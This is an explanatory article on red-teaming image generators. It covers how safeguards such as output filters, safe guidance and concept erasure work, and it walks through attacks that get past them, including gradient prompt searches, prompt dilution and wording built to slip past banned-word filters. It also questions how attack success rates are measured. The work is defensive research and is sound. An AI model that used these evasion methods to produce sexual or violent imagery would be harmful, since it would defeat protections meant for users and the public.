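# Red-teaming text-to-image models: searching for unsafe outputs, reusing past attacks, and measuring coverage

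## Image generators, their safeguards and what counts as a successful attack

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on billions of captioned pictures from the internet, including pornography, gore and hateful imagery. To keep such material out of the results, they add safeguards: filters on prompts, filters on finished images, or changes to the model itself. Red-teamers test these safeguards by attacking them, looking for prompts that make the model produce images the safeguards should prevent. The practice comes from computer security, where, as Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Prompting4Debugging*, testers search a system for weaknesses so that its owner can repair them.

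Most published attacks target Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that anyone can download. The way it works explains how the main safeguards operate and why several of them fail.

### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. To reduce the computation this takes, Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers (the latent) and a decoder that restores the image. The diffusion model does all its denoising on the latent, which the decoder then turns into a picture in a single pass.

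Training is a guessing exercise. The developers take the latent of a training image, add a known amount of noise $\epsilon$, and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ so that its prediction of that noise comes as close as possible to the truth:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $c$ is the caption, encoded as a list of vectors by a text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The noise predictor, a network called a U-Net, receives the vectors through its cross-attention layers, which relate each part of the latent to each part of the text. The caption affects the image only through these layers, so several safeguards act on them or on the text encoder.

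To generate an image, the software starts with a latent of pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise in it and subtracts a little, for perhaps 25 to 50 steps. A number called the random seed determines the initial noise. The same prompt, seed and settings produce the same image, but changing the seed changes the image. A prompt that produces a harmless image with one seed may therefore produce an unsafe one with another, so testers must decide how many seeds to try.

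Left like this, the model follows prompts only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They worked with models that generate an image from a class label, such as a breed of dog, and dropped the label at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with the label and without. In a text-to-image model the caption takes the label's place. At each step of generation the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

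$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w = s-1$ instead.) At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the model uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the result goes past that prediction. For example, if one element of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95. Higher values make the images match the prompt more closely but vary less (*Generative Models*, 2026). Two of the best-known safeguards use the same arithmetic with the sign reversed.

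### Where a safeguard can act

The first safeguard is to filter unsafe images out of the training data. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained it on over 2.3 billion English image-text pairs without removing the images that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on 4,703 risky prompts and counted the images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 such images and version 2.0 produced 417, roughly half as many.

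A prompt filter can refuse a request before generation starts, but it can miss harmless-looking text, which often produces unsafe images. When Schramowski and colleagues scored the same 4,703 prompts with an automatic toxicity rater, only 1.5% counted as toxic, although the prompts produced unsafe images at a high rate.

A request that passes the input filter reaches the denoising loop. A safeguard can alter the guidance at each denoising step, or the developer can alter the model's weights in advance. An output filter then inspects the finished picture and withholds it if it flags the picture as unsafe. Stable Diffusion 1.4 shipped with an output filter, a classifier built on CLIP that flags sexual content. Users can delete this filter because the code is public, and Schramowski and colleagues found that a public website was already generating pictures that the filter would have withheld.

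Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), their own proposal, works on the guidance. Besides the prompt $c_p$, the software encodes a fixed text $c_S$ that lists unsafe concepts such as hate, violence and nudity, and subtracts a safety term $\gamma$:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

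The bracket in $\gamma$ is the direction in which the unsafe text would move the image. The weight $\mu$ applies element by element and is zero wherever the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unsafe text by at least a set threshold, which leaves the image unchanged there. Two refinements limit the damage to ordinary images. A warm-up period leaves the first steps uncorrected so that the composition can form, and a momentum term strengthens the correction where its direction stays the same from step to step.

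Schramowski and colleagues offered four presets for SLD. They generated ten images per prompt and used automatic classifiers to identify unsafe ones. The unsafe share fell from 39% without SLD to 29%, 19%, 13% and, at the maximum setting, 9%. They estimated the classifiers' false alarm rate at about 9% too, and took most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting to be false alarms. That may be right, but it can't be confirmed with the same classifiers. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch SLD off, just as they can the output filter.

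### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a safeguard that survives the release of the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), is the standard example of concept erasure, which means changing a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. They keep a frozen copy of the original model (weights $\theta^*$) and train a second copy to match this target whenever the prompt is the concept $c$:

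$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\ \leftarrow\ \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

This is the guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$. At each training step, the edited model produces a partly denoised image for the concept, and the frozen copy predicts the noise twice, with and without the concept's name. The edited model then learns to shift its prediction in the opposite direction from the shift the name causes in the frozen copy. The aim is a new distribution of images proportional to $P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}$, so an image becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$. Training requires no new images, and a thousand small updates are enough.

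A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the words in the prompt. This variant suits an artist's style, which users normally request by name. ESD-u changes all the other layers and suppresses the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images don't mention nudity.

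The 2023 paper claims that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". But *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automated attack called UnlearnDiffAtk has a success rate of 73.24% against an ESD model with nudity erased. One likely reason is that ESD trains the model's response to the concept's name, so other text may still lead to the same images. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) explains that some erasure methods steer generation away from a concept that the model can still draw, while others destroy the model's ability to draw it.

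Zhang and colleagues responded with AdvUnlearn, which trains the erasure against attacks. It alternates between searching for a small change to the concept's text that makes the current model produce the forbidden content again and updating the weights to erase that altered text as well. Combining this scheme directly with ESD cut the attack's success rate to 43.48% but made ordinary images worse. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), rose from 18.18 to 26.48, against 16.7 for the original model. AdvUnlearn therefore adds a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts, and it edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The edited encoder can also be used in other models, though only those that use CLIP, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points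 out.

Three more safeguards appear often in attack experiments:

- *Receler* (2023) leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trained "eraser" to each cross-attention layer, with the same kind of negative target as ESD.
- SAFREE needs no training; it finds the words in a prompt that lie close to unsafe concepts and shifts their vectors away before denoising begins.
- RECE, short for reliable and efficient concept erasure, is a later method that, like ESD, edits the U-Net.

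### Access and intent

An attacker with white-box access can read the target's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would change the model's predictions. An attacker with black-box access can only submit prompts and see the outputs. Both kinds of attack are possible on an open model, but only black-box attacks are possible on a commercial service. A tester can still find a prompt with a white-box attack on an open model and then try it on the service. Transfer refers to how often such prompts also work there.

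The "target" of an attack can be a bare model or a whole system with every filter switched on, and the choice affects how hard the attack is. When Chin and colleagues ran their white-box attack, P4D, against SLD at its maximum setting, one variant succeeded on 25.67% of prompts. When they switched the safety guidance off during the search and back on for the final test, the same variant succeeded on 40.98%. The safeguard had made weaknesses harder for the search to find without removing them, so a tester who relied on the lower figure would have overrated the safeguard.

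Users also differ in intent. Some want an unsafe picture and will rephrase and retry until they get one, while others get one by accident. Schramowski and colleagues studied the accidental case by asking Stable Diffusion for 100 images for each of 50 countries, using a short neutral phrase about the human body and changing only the country. On average, 35% of the images were explicit nudes, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. The prompts didn't ask for nudity; the association came from the training data. The relevant measure for determined users is whether they can get any unsafe image at all. A method built to estimate that is a poor guide to how often ordinary users get one without asking, which is the measure that matters for them.

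### The I2P prompts and the automatic judges

The 4,703 prompts in the experiments above are called I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts", and later studies have used them more than any other set. Schramowski and colleagues built I2P around seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They wrote 26 keywords and phrases for these categories and searched for each one in Lexica, a public collection of images that users had made with Stable Diffusion. They kept the prompts behind the top 250 images for each search, then removed duplicates. I2P also includes the seed and guidance scale for each prompt, so that others can reproduce an image exactly.

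An I2P prompt is not guaranteed to produce an unsafe image, because Lexica ranks pictures by their similarity to the search phrase. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of unsafe images ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. The prompts are a sample of what users of one model typed in 2022, and were not written to defeat a safeguard. Attack researchers mostly use them as starting points, altering them until a protected model fails.

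Checking tens of thousands of images by hand is impractical, so most studies rely on two programs, NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet covers only nudity. It includes a classifier, which scores the whole image, and a detector, which locates particular body parts. Q16 covers a much wider range of content, but it only labels an image as inappropriate or not, without naming the kind of harm. Schramowski and colleagues built Q16 by adapting CLIP with images that people had rated for moral acceptability, and they report that it tends to flag harmless images.

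Two studies that both say "judged by NudeNet" may still apply different rules. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. For P4D, an image was unsafe if NudeNet's classifier score passed 0.45. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, set the bar at 0.8 and also counted any image in which the detector found a sensitive body part. (The two papers share a first author. The method in the second goes by the name ICER.)

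### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Some papers, including those on P4D and ICER, call it the failure rate, meaning how often the safeguard fails. It is a human-verified success rate if people have confirmed each violation. The definition of attack success rate doesn't specify what counts as one attempt.

Suppose a tester generates three images from each of four prompts, twelve in all. The judge marks some as unsafe, and the tester notes which of those show what the prompt was meant to produce rather than an unrelated unsafe scene.

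| Prompt | Unsafe images, of 3 | Unsafe images that also match the intended content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The success rate per image is 4 out of 12, or 33%. If a prompt counts as successful when any of its three images is unsafe, the rate per prompt is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If an unsafe image must also match the intended content, the same 12 images give rates of 2 out of 12 (17%) per image and 2 out of 4 (50%) per prompt.

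The gap between counting by prompt and counting by image widens with more images per prompt. If every image had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, at least one would be unsafe in 49% of batches of three and in 89% of batches of ten. Counting by prompt suits a determined user, who can keep generating images, while counting by image comes closer to the experience of someone who wants a single picture.

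P4D and ICER both count a prompt as a success if any of three images is unsafe. ICER adds the matching requirement. A program compares the image from the rewritten prompt with the image from the original one, and the attempt goes forward only if their similarity is at least 0.7. Chin and colleagues report that when they applied this check, the success rate of PEZ, an older method for optimising prompts, fell from 72.75% to 9.87%, while ICER's fell from 80.19% to 57.37%. (Their text gives ESD as the target, but their results table lists the final figures under SLD at its maximum setting.) Most of the unsafe images PEZ produced were not the ones the original prompts described.

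An attack's success rate depends on which prompts are used to test it. For P4D, Chin and colleagues started with 854 I2P prompts related to nudity and kept those that produced unsafe images on the unprotected model but safe ones on the protected model. For ESD, this left 361 prompts. A 50% success rate on this set would mean that the attack produced unsafe images in half of the cases ESD had handled correctly, not in half of all requests to an ESD model. Success rates also don't measure coverage, which is how much of the range of possible unsafe behaviour the test examined.

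### The models of late 2026

Few people would now choose Stable Diffusion 1.4 for new work. *InGuard* (September 2026), from a team at Alibaba, lists Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage, FLUX and Z-Image among the modern models with downloadable weights. These still turn noise into a picture in steps, but the field has largely moved from the U-Net to transformer networks. It has also largely moved to flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise towards image. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes another shift, to multimodal large language models, which handle text and generate images within one architecture.

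The safeguards have changed too. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with only an output filter for sexual content, and researchers added SLD or concept erasure in experiments. *InGuard* describes today's conventional protection as a classifier on the prompt combined with a classifier on the finished image. Alibaba's own system puts the checks inside the generator: one component grades the prompt from the text encoder's output, another shifts risky prompts towards a safe picture, and a third inspects the latent partway through and can stop the process. Alibaba reports a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% across five models, on a benchmark it also built. Commercial services such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E use several layers of filtering, whose exact workings are not public. A prompt that gets past concept erasure would still have to get past these other safeguards.

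Some older defences do not work on newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD failed to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different noise schedule from the one ESD relies on. Researchers have since designed erasure methods for flow-matching models, including *FlowErase-RL* (2026). An attack's success rate against ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore measures its performance against a defence that would need replacing on a current model.

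Newer models are not inherently safer. With all external safeguards off, Leng and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and used OpenAI's Moderation API to classify them. On a set of long, descriptive unsafe prompts, the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 28% and 20% unsafe images, while the five multimodal language models ranged from 30% to 61%. Part of the gap reflects differences in the models' ability to draw what a prompt describes. On 50 prompts with complicated wording, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures 80% of the time, and almost as often when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. Garbled pictures are classified as safe, so a low attack success rate can mean either that the safeguards worked or that the model could not draw what the prompt described.

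The old prompts vary in how well they still work. The Alibaba team generated one image per prompt on each of its five models and used a vision-language model to check the results for pornographic content. Depending on the model, 3% to 16% of the images from I2P prompts were unsafe. The range was 45% to 60% for prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack optimised against early versions of Stable Diffusion, and 1% to 26% for those from MMA-Diffusion, which was tuned against similarly old models. So even without filters, an attack's success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a poor guide to how well its prompts will work on a model from 2026.

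## Experiments that search for each prompt from scratch

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, examined the output filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter's code was public, but its developers had not documented it, and they had released the list of forbidden concepts only as vectors of numbers. Rando and colleagues worked out the rule from the code. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector $v$, called an embedding. The filter compares $v$ with 17 stored vectors $u_1,\dots,u_{17}$, each of them the CLIP embedding of some unknown piece of text, and withholds the picture if

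$$\cos(v,u_i)>\tau_i\quad\text{for any } i$$

The cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, and $\tau_i$ is a threshold set separately for each concept. When a picture comes close to any of three further "special care" vectors, all 17 thresholds drop, which makes the filter stricter.

To recover the hidden text, Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for vectors that matched the stored ones, much as one recovers a weak password from its hash. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts were depictions of children. None concerned violence or gore, and the filter did not block such images even when prompts asked for them plainly.

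The filter also missed some of the nudity it was built to catch. An embedding summarises the whole picture, so an explicit figure in a busy scene changes the embedding less than the same figure alone. Rando and colleagues call adding unrelated detail "prompt dilution", and one diluted prompt evaded the filter about half the time. They tried a handful of prompts, not a systematic set, so this is no estimate of how often the filter fails. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in swimwear, but none when Joe Biden or an unnamed man took his place.

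The developers said they hid the list to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because people building products on the filter couldn't know that it ignored violence.

They wrote their test prompts by hand. Later researchers automated the search and mostly aimed it at models with concept erasure or safety guidance.

### Searching with gradients

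P4D, the white-box attack by Chin and colleagues, uses an unprotected model as a guide. It starts with a prompt $P$ that makes ordinary Stable Diffusion draw a nude but that a protected copy handles safely, and looks for another prompt $P^*$ that makes the protected copy behave as the ordinary model does for $P$. The search goes like this:

1. The ordinary model generates the unsafe image from $P$, and the encoder compresses it into a latent.
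2. The software adds noise to the latent, giving $z_t$ at some step $t$.
3. Both models predict the noise in $z_t$, the ordinary one with $P$ and the protected one with $P^*$.
4. The gradient of the difference between the two predictions shows how to change $P^*$, and the search returns to the second step.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,P,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,P^*,t)\rVert_2^2$$

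where $\theta$ stands for the ordinary model's weights and $\theta'$ for the protected model's. Neither set changes. If the two models predict the same noise from the same starting point, denoising should lead them to similar pictures.

Prompts consist of tokens (words or fragments of words), and a gradient can't turn one token gradually into another. P4D therefore keeps a list of continuous vectors. Before each prediction, it replaces every vector with the nearest real token, then applies the resulting gradient to the continuous vector. It makes 3,000 updates per prompt, generating a picture every 50 updates and keeping the prompt whose picture looks most like the original unsafe picture. A version called P4D-N searches for 16 tokens from scratch, while P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts a trainable token after every third token.

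On the 361 nudity prompts that ESD had handled safely, P4D-N succeeded on 50.65% and P4D-K on 47.19%. At least one of the two worked on 66.58%. Some of these successes reflect instability, because any change of wording gives the model another chance to fail, but shuffling the prompt's words at random succeeded on only 11.36% and inserting random tokens on only 14.13%. The search also recovered ordinary objects that ESD models had been trained to forget. The two versions together succeeded on 56.64% of prompts for cars and 72.74% for French horns.

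P4D runs two diffusion models, one protected and one unprotected. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that doesn't need the unprotected model. It uses only the protected model and one picture $x_{\text{tgt}}$ that shows the forbidden content. The attack searches for the caption that best fits this picture, as measured by the protected model.

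The derivation treats the diffusion model as a classifier. Suppose an image $x$ has several candidate captions, all equally likely beforehand. The more accurately the model predicts the image's noise when given a caption, the more probable that caption is:

$$p(c_i\,|\,x)=\frac{\exp(-e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j)},\qquad e_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c_i,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

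The attack should find the prompt $c'$ with the highest probability for $x_{\text{tgt}}$, which amounts to minimising $\sum_j\exp(e'-e_j)$, where $e'$ is the error for $c'$. That sum runs over all the rival captions, and it isn't obvious which captions belong in it. But each term is at most $\tfrac12\exp(2e')+\tfrac12\exp(-2e_j)$, and only the first half of this bound depends on $c'$. Zhang and colleagues drop the rest, which leaves

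$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_{\text{tgt},t},c',t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the same objective the developers used to train the model, except that the attacker adjusts the caption instead of the weights.

UnlearnDiffAtk puts five new tokens in front of an I2P prompt and improves them over 40 rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that it succeeded on 76.05% of 142 nudity prompts against ESD, compared with 69.71% for P4D. On violence and illegal activity, the two attacks' success rates against ESD were within a percentage point of each other, so the clearer gain is in speed. UnlearnDiffAtk takes 26 minutes per prompt on one graphics card, while P4D takes 35.

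These rates include prompts that already produced a violation before the attack, whereas Chin and colleagues excluded such prompts from their test. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with erased objects better show what the attack adds. They used 50 prompts per object. An ESD model trained not to generate churches still generated one for 14% of the unaltered prompts and for 60% after the attack. The rate rose from 4% to 54% for parachutes and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks.

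The target picture does not have to come from the original model. When Zhang and colleagues took the target pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, the attack success rate against ESD on nudity was 73.94%, almost unchanged.

### Ring-A-Bell and the text encoder

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both need the target's weights. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, worked with a text encoder alone. They wrote $N$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest, such as a violent and a peaceful version of one scene, and averaged the differences between their embeddings:

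$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{c})-f(P_i^{\neg c})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{c}$ is the prompt with the concept and $P_i^{\neg c}$ the one without it. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out, so the average $\hat c$ is a direction that stands for the concept. Ring-A-Bell adds some multiple $\eta$ of this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$ and looks for a string of real tokens $\hat P$ whose embedding lands nearby:

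$$\min_{\hat P}\ \lVert f(\hat P)-\big(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\big)\rVert^2$$

The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 200 random prompts and repeatedly recombines and mutates the best of them for 3,000 generations. It never queries the target, Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, the target also encodes its prompts with CLIP, so an attacker who has CLIP already has an important part of the target.

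Hsu and colleagues took 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P and generated one image for each. They used NudeNet's detector to identify nudity and Q16 to identify violence. They ran each attack with and without Stable Diffusion's output filter, which Rando and colleagues had reverse-engineered. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of three settings of Ring-A-Bell produced an unsafe image.

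| Target and concept | Original prompts, no filter | Ring-A-Bell, no filter | Ring-A-Bell, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 12.63% | 55.79% | 22.11% |
| SLD at maximum, nudity | 2.11% | 57.89% | 15.79% |
| ESD, violence | 42.4% | 86% | 84% |
| SLD at maximum, violence | 16% | 40.4% | 38.4% |

The filter stopped well over half of the successful nudity attacks but almost none of the violent ones, as expected, since it has no concept for violence.

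A side experiment shows how the choice of judge can affect these results. When the violence direction came from 20 pairs about blood, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 66% of prompts against ESD. When Hsu and colleagues added pairs about guns and robbery, the rate fell to 54%. They suggest that the judge, Q16, detects blood more easily. If so, an attack can raise its score by focusing on the kind of violence the judge detects best, even if the target is no less safe.

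The published success rates of the three attacks can't be compared directly because the attacks were set up too differently. The times below are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Attack | What the search needs | Nudity prompts | What counts as nudity | Work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Weights of the protected model and an unprotected one | 361 for ESD, all safe beforehand | NudeNet's classifier passes 0.45 on any of three images | 3,000 gradient steps, about 35 minutes |
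| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights of the protected model and a target picture | 142, including any already unsafe | NudeNet detects nudity | 40 rounds, about 26 minutes |
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder | 95, including any already unsafe | NudeNet's detector finds exposed body parts in one image | 3,000 generations, no queries to the target |

### What gradient access can establish

A successful white-box attack on an erased model shows that the weights can still produce the concept. Five extra tokens hold far too little information to spell out a picture, so the picture has to come from the network. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody can circumvent ESD even with access to the weights. (For SLD the attacks prove less, since SLD never altered the weights.)

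A failed attack shows much less than a successful one. Chin and colleagues also ran P4D without converting its vectors into real tokens. This version could search every real prompt as well as inputs that no one could type, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with it. But its success rate against ESD was 13.32%, compared with 50.65% for P4D-N, so the optimiser must have missed solutions that existed. A low success rate may therefore reflect a poor search as much as a safe model, including when a safeguard interferes with the search, as SLD did.

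Finding a weakness with gradient access also doesn't show whether ordinary users would ever come across it. People won't accidentally type a gibberish prompt that takes thousands of gradient steps to find. Someone who wants such pictures and can run a model at home has no use for the prompt either, because the unprotected Stable Diffusion is free to download. Chin and colleagues answer that a model should not produce forbidden content, however unlikely the prompt. That is a reasonable standard for a method that claims to have erased a concept, but it doesn't measure how much harm the weakness would cause.

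Breaking a protected model also doesn't show that a filtered product is exposed. Chin and colleagues took nudity prompts that had broken all four of their protected models and tried them on other systems. The prompts succeeded 56.14% of the time on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3, which refused some requests and removed the nudity from most of the pictures it did produce. Only 37.28% of the prompts P4D-N had found worked on all four protected models, so this test used its strongest ones. The services have changed since that test in early 2024, so claims about current products need separate evidence.

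Ring-A-Bell's results on commercial services need even more care, because Hsu and colleagues report no success rates, only how many tokens they had to change or add per prompt before the wanted content appeared. For nudity, the average was 36.75 on Midjourney and 44.5 on DALL·E 2. The algorithm's prompts were only 16 tokens long, so most of the wording that got through must have come from the researchers' own editing. For violence, the average was about five tokens on Midjourney and 35.5 on DALL·E 2.

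### Searching with queries only

A tester without the model's weights can still submit a prompt, look at the result and try again. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to do this against systems protected by safety filters. A program changes the prompt, receives a score that depends on what the system returns, and becomes more likely to repeat changes that scored well. It needs no gradients from the target.

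Searching from scratch for each prompt takes many queries, and a commercial service can charge for each one or close an account that keeps setting off its filter. *SneakyPrompt* notes that prompts from earlier attacks may not be reusable, because the system can pick a new random seed each time. If a service hides its seeds, one unsafe picture may be luck, and a tester has to repeat the prompt to find out.

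Reinforcement learning also has a habit of settling on whatever works. Once the program has found a few successful prompts, it earns the most by producing them over and over. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, countered this by paying the program for novelty. They train a small language model $\pi$ to write prompts $x$ that draw a response $y$ from the target, and maximise

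$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\,|\,z)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

$R(y)$ is a classifier's score for how harmful the response is, and $z$ is the text that $\pi$ starts from. The second term penalises $\pi$ for drifting away from an ordinary language model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps the prompts close to natural language, and the third rewards randomness. The novelty rewards $B_i$ compare each new prompt with all the earlier ones, which the method uses only to avoid writing similar prompts. One reward is based on shared sequences of words and the other on similarity of meaning, and both fall as the new prompt gets closer to the earlier ones.

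Hong and colleagues' main experiments target language models, though $R$ could equally be the score of an image classifier. With two instruction-following models as targets and 40,000 prompts per run, the novelty rewards produced more toxic responses and more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning. On a text-continuation task, they also tried two simpler ways to get variety, raising the sampling temperature and changing the weight $\beta$, but neither matched the novelty rewards.

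The developers of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard test. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from it, according to the classifier, but some of the examples they print are polite, muddled refusals. In one, the model tells the questioner that they can't realistically become a doctor because they are a language model, and the classifier puts the chance of toxicity at 94%. When 16 people tried to provoke the same model, none of their 100 attempts scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that automated testing can find much that people overlook. But the search may instead have found the classifier's mistakes, which people trying to provoke real abuse had no reason to look for. Any search that maximises a judge's score runs this risk, whether the judge scores text or images.

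Black-box testing can also look for unsafe pictures that users get without asking for them. *ART* (2024) searches only for safe prompts that yield unsafe images, arguing that these are what threaten well-meaning users. It combines a language model with a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, and adds several detectors. The detectors matter more here than in P4D or Ring-A-Bell because both the prompt and the picture must be judged, and an unsafe picture from an openly unsafe prompt doesn't count. *ART* contrasts its approach with Adversarial Nibbler, a project in which experts and members of the public made the same two judgements by hand.

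A successful gradient attack shows that some text makes the model produce forbidden content. If a harmless sentence does the same, an ordinary customer could trigger the fault by accident, and a prompt filter has little in the sentence to catch.

### From token strings to readable prompts

The token strings from gradient and genetic searches have two weaknesses against even a simple prompt filter. They often include openly sexual or violent words, since nothing in the objective discourages them, and a list of banned words catches those. Hsu and colleagues found that Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the image generator Gen-2 would have blocked nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's original nudity prompts. The rest of the string tends to be nonsense, and software can measure that too. The usual measure is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each token $s_t$ in view of the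 tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\,|\,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the language model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. A filter can refuse any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen limit, but it might also refuse prompts from some honest users, since many people write image prompts as strings of keywords, which can have high perplexity.

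In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to get past both kinds of filter by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to add a readable ending of up to 15 tokens to a harmless prompt. Training alternates between searching for good endings and fine-tuning the model on the results. The search builds each ending one token at a time, keeping the four best candidates at every step. It sends candidate prompts to the target and scores each picture by its CLIP similarity to 50 unsafe images and a list of unsafe words. It also penalizes high perplexity and discourages words on a banned list.

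AutoPrompt stores successful endings in a buffer and trains the language model on the best of them, so it uses past attacks only during training. The trained model writes an ending for a new prompt in a single attempt, without retrieving stored attacks.

For nudity, Liu and colleagues tested each protected model on 200 I2P prompts that had not previously produced an unsafe image on it. They used NudeNet to check three images per prompt, with P4D's threshold of 0.45. The paper states the rule for success backwards, evidently by mistake. Prompts from every method first had to pass a filter that rejected any prompt containing one of the 23 banned words.

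| Method | ESD | SLD at maximum | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 18.5% | 52.0% | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| P4D, both versions | 41.5% | 62.5% | 41.5% | 9.5% |
| AutoPrompt's fixed phrase alone | 32.0% | 6.5% | 30.5% | 19.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 61.5% | 70.5% | 36.5% | 30.5% |

Liu and colleagues say that AutoPrompt achieves the highest success rate, but in their table P4D does better against Receler, and also on violence against both Receler and SLD. The comparison also favours AutoPrompt because it was trained to avoid the words the filter rejects, while the older attacks did not use the list. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty for banned words, the filter blocked 87% of AutoPrompt's prompts, and its success rate against ESD fell to 9.5%. A developer with a different list might block more of the prompts AutoPrompt produces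 with the penalty, and an attacker could presumably bar the same words from P4D's search.

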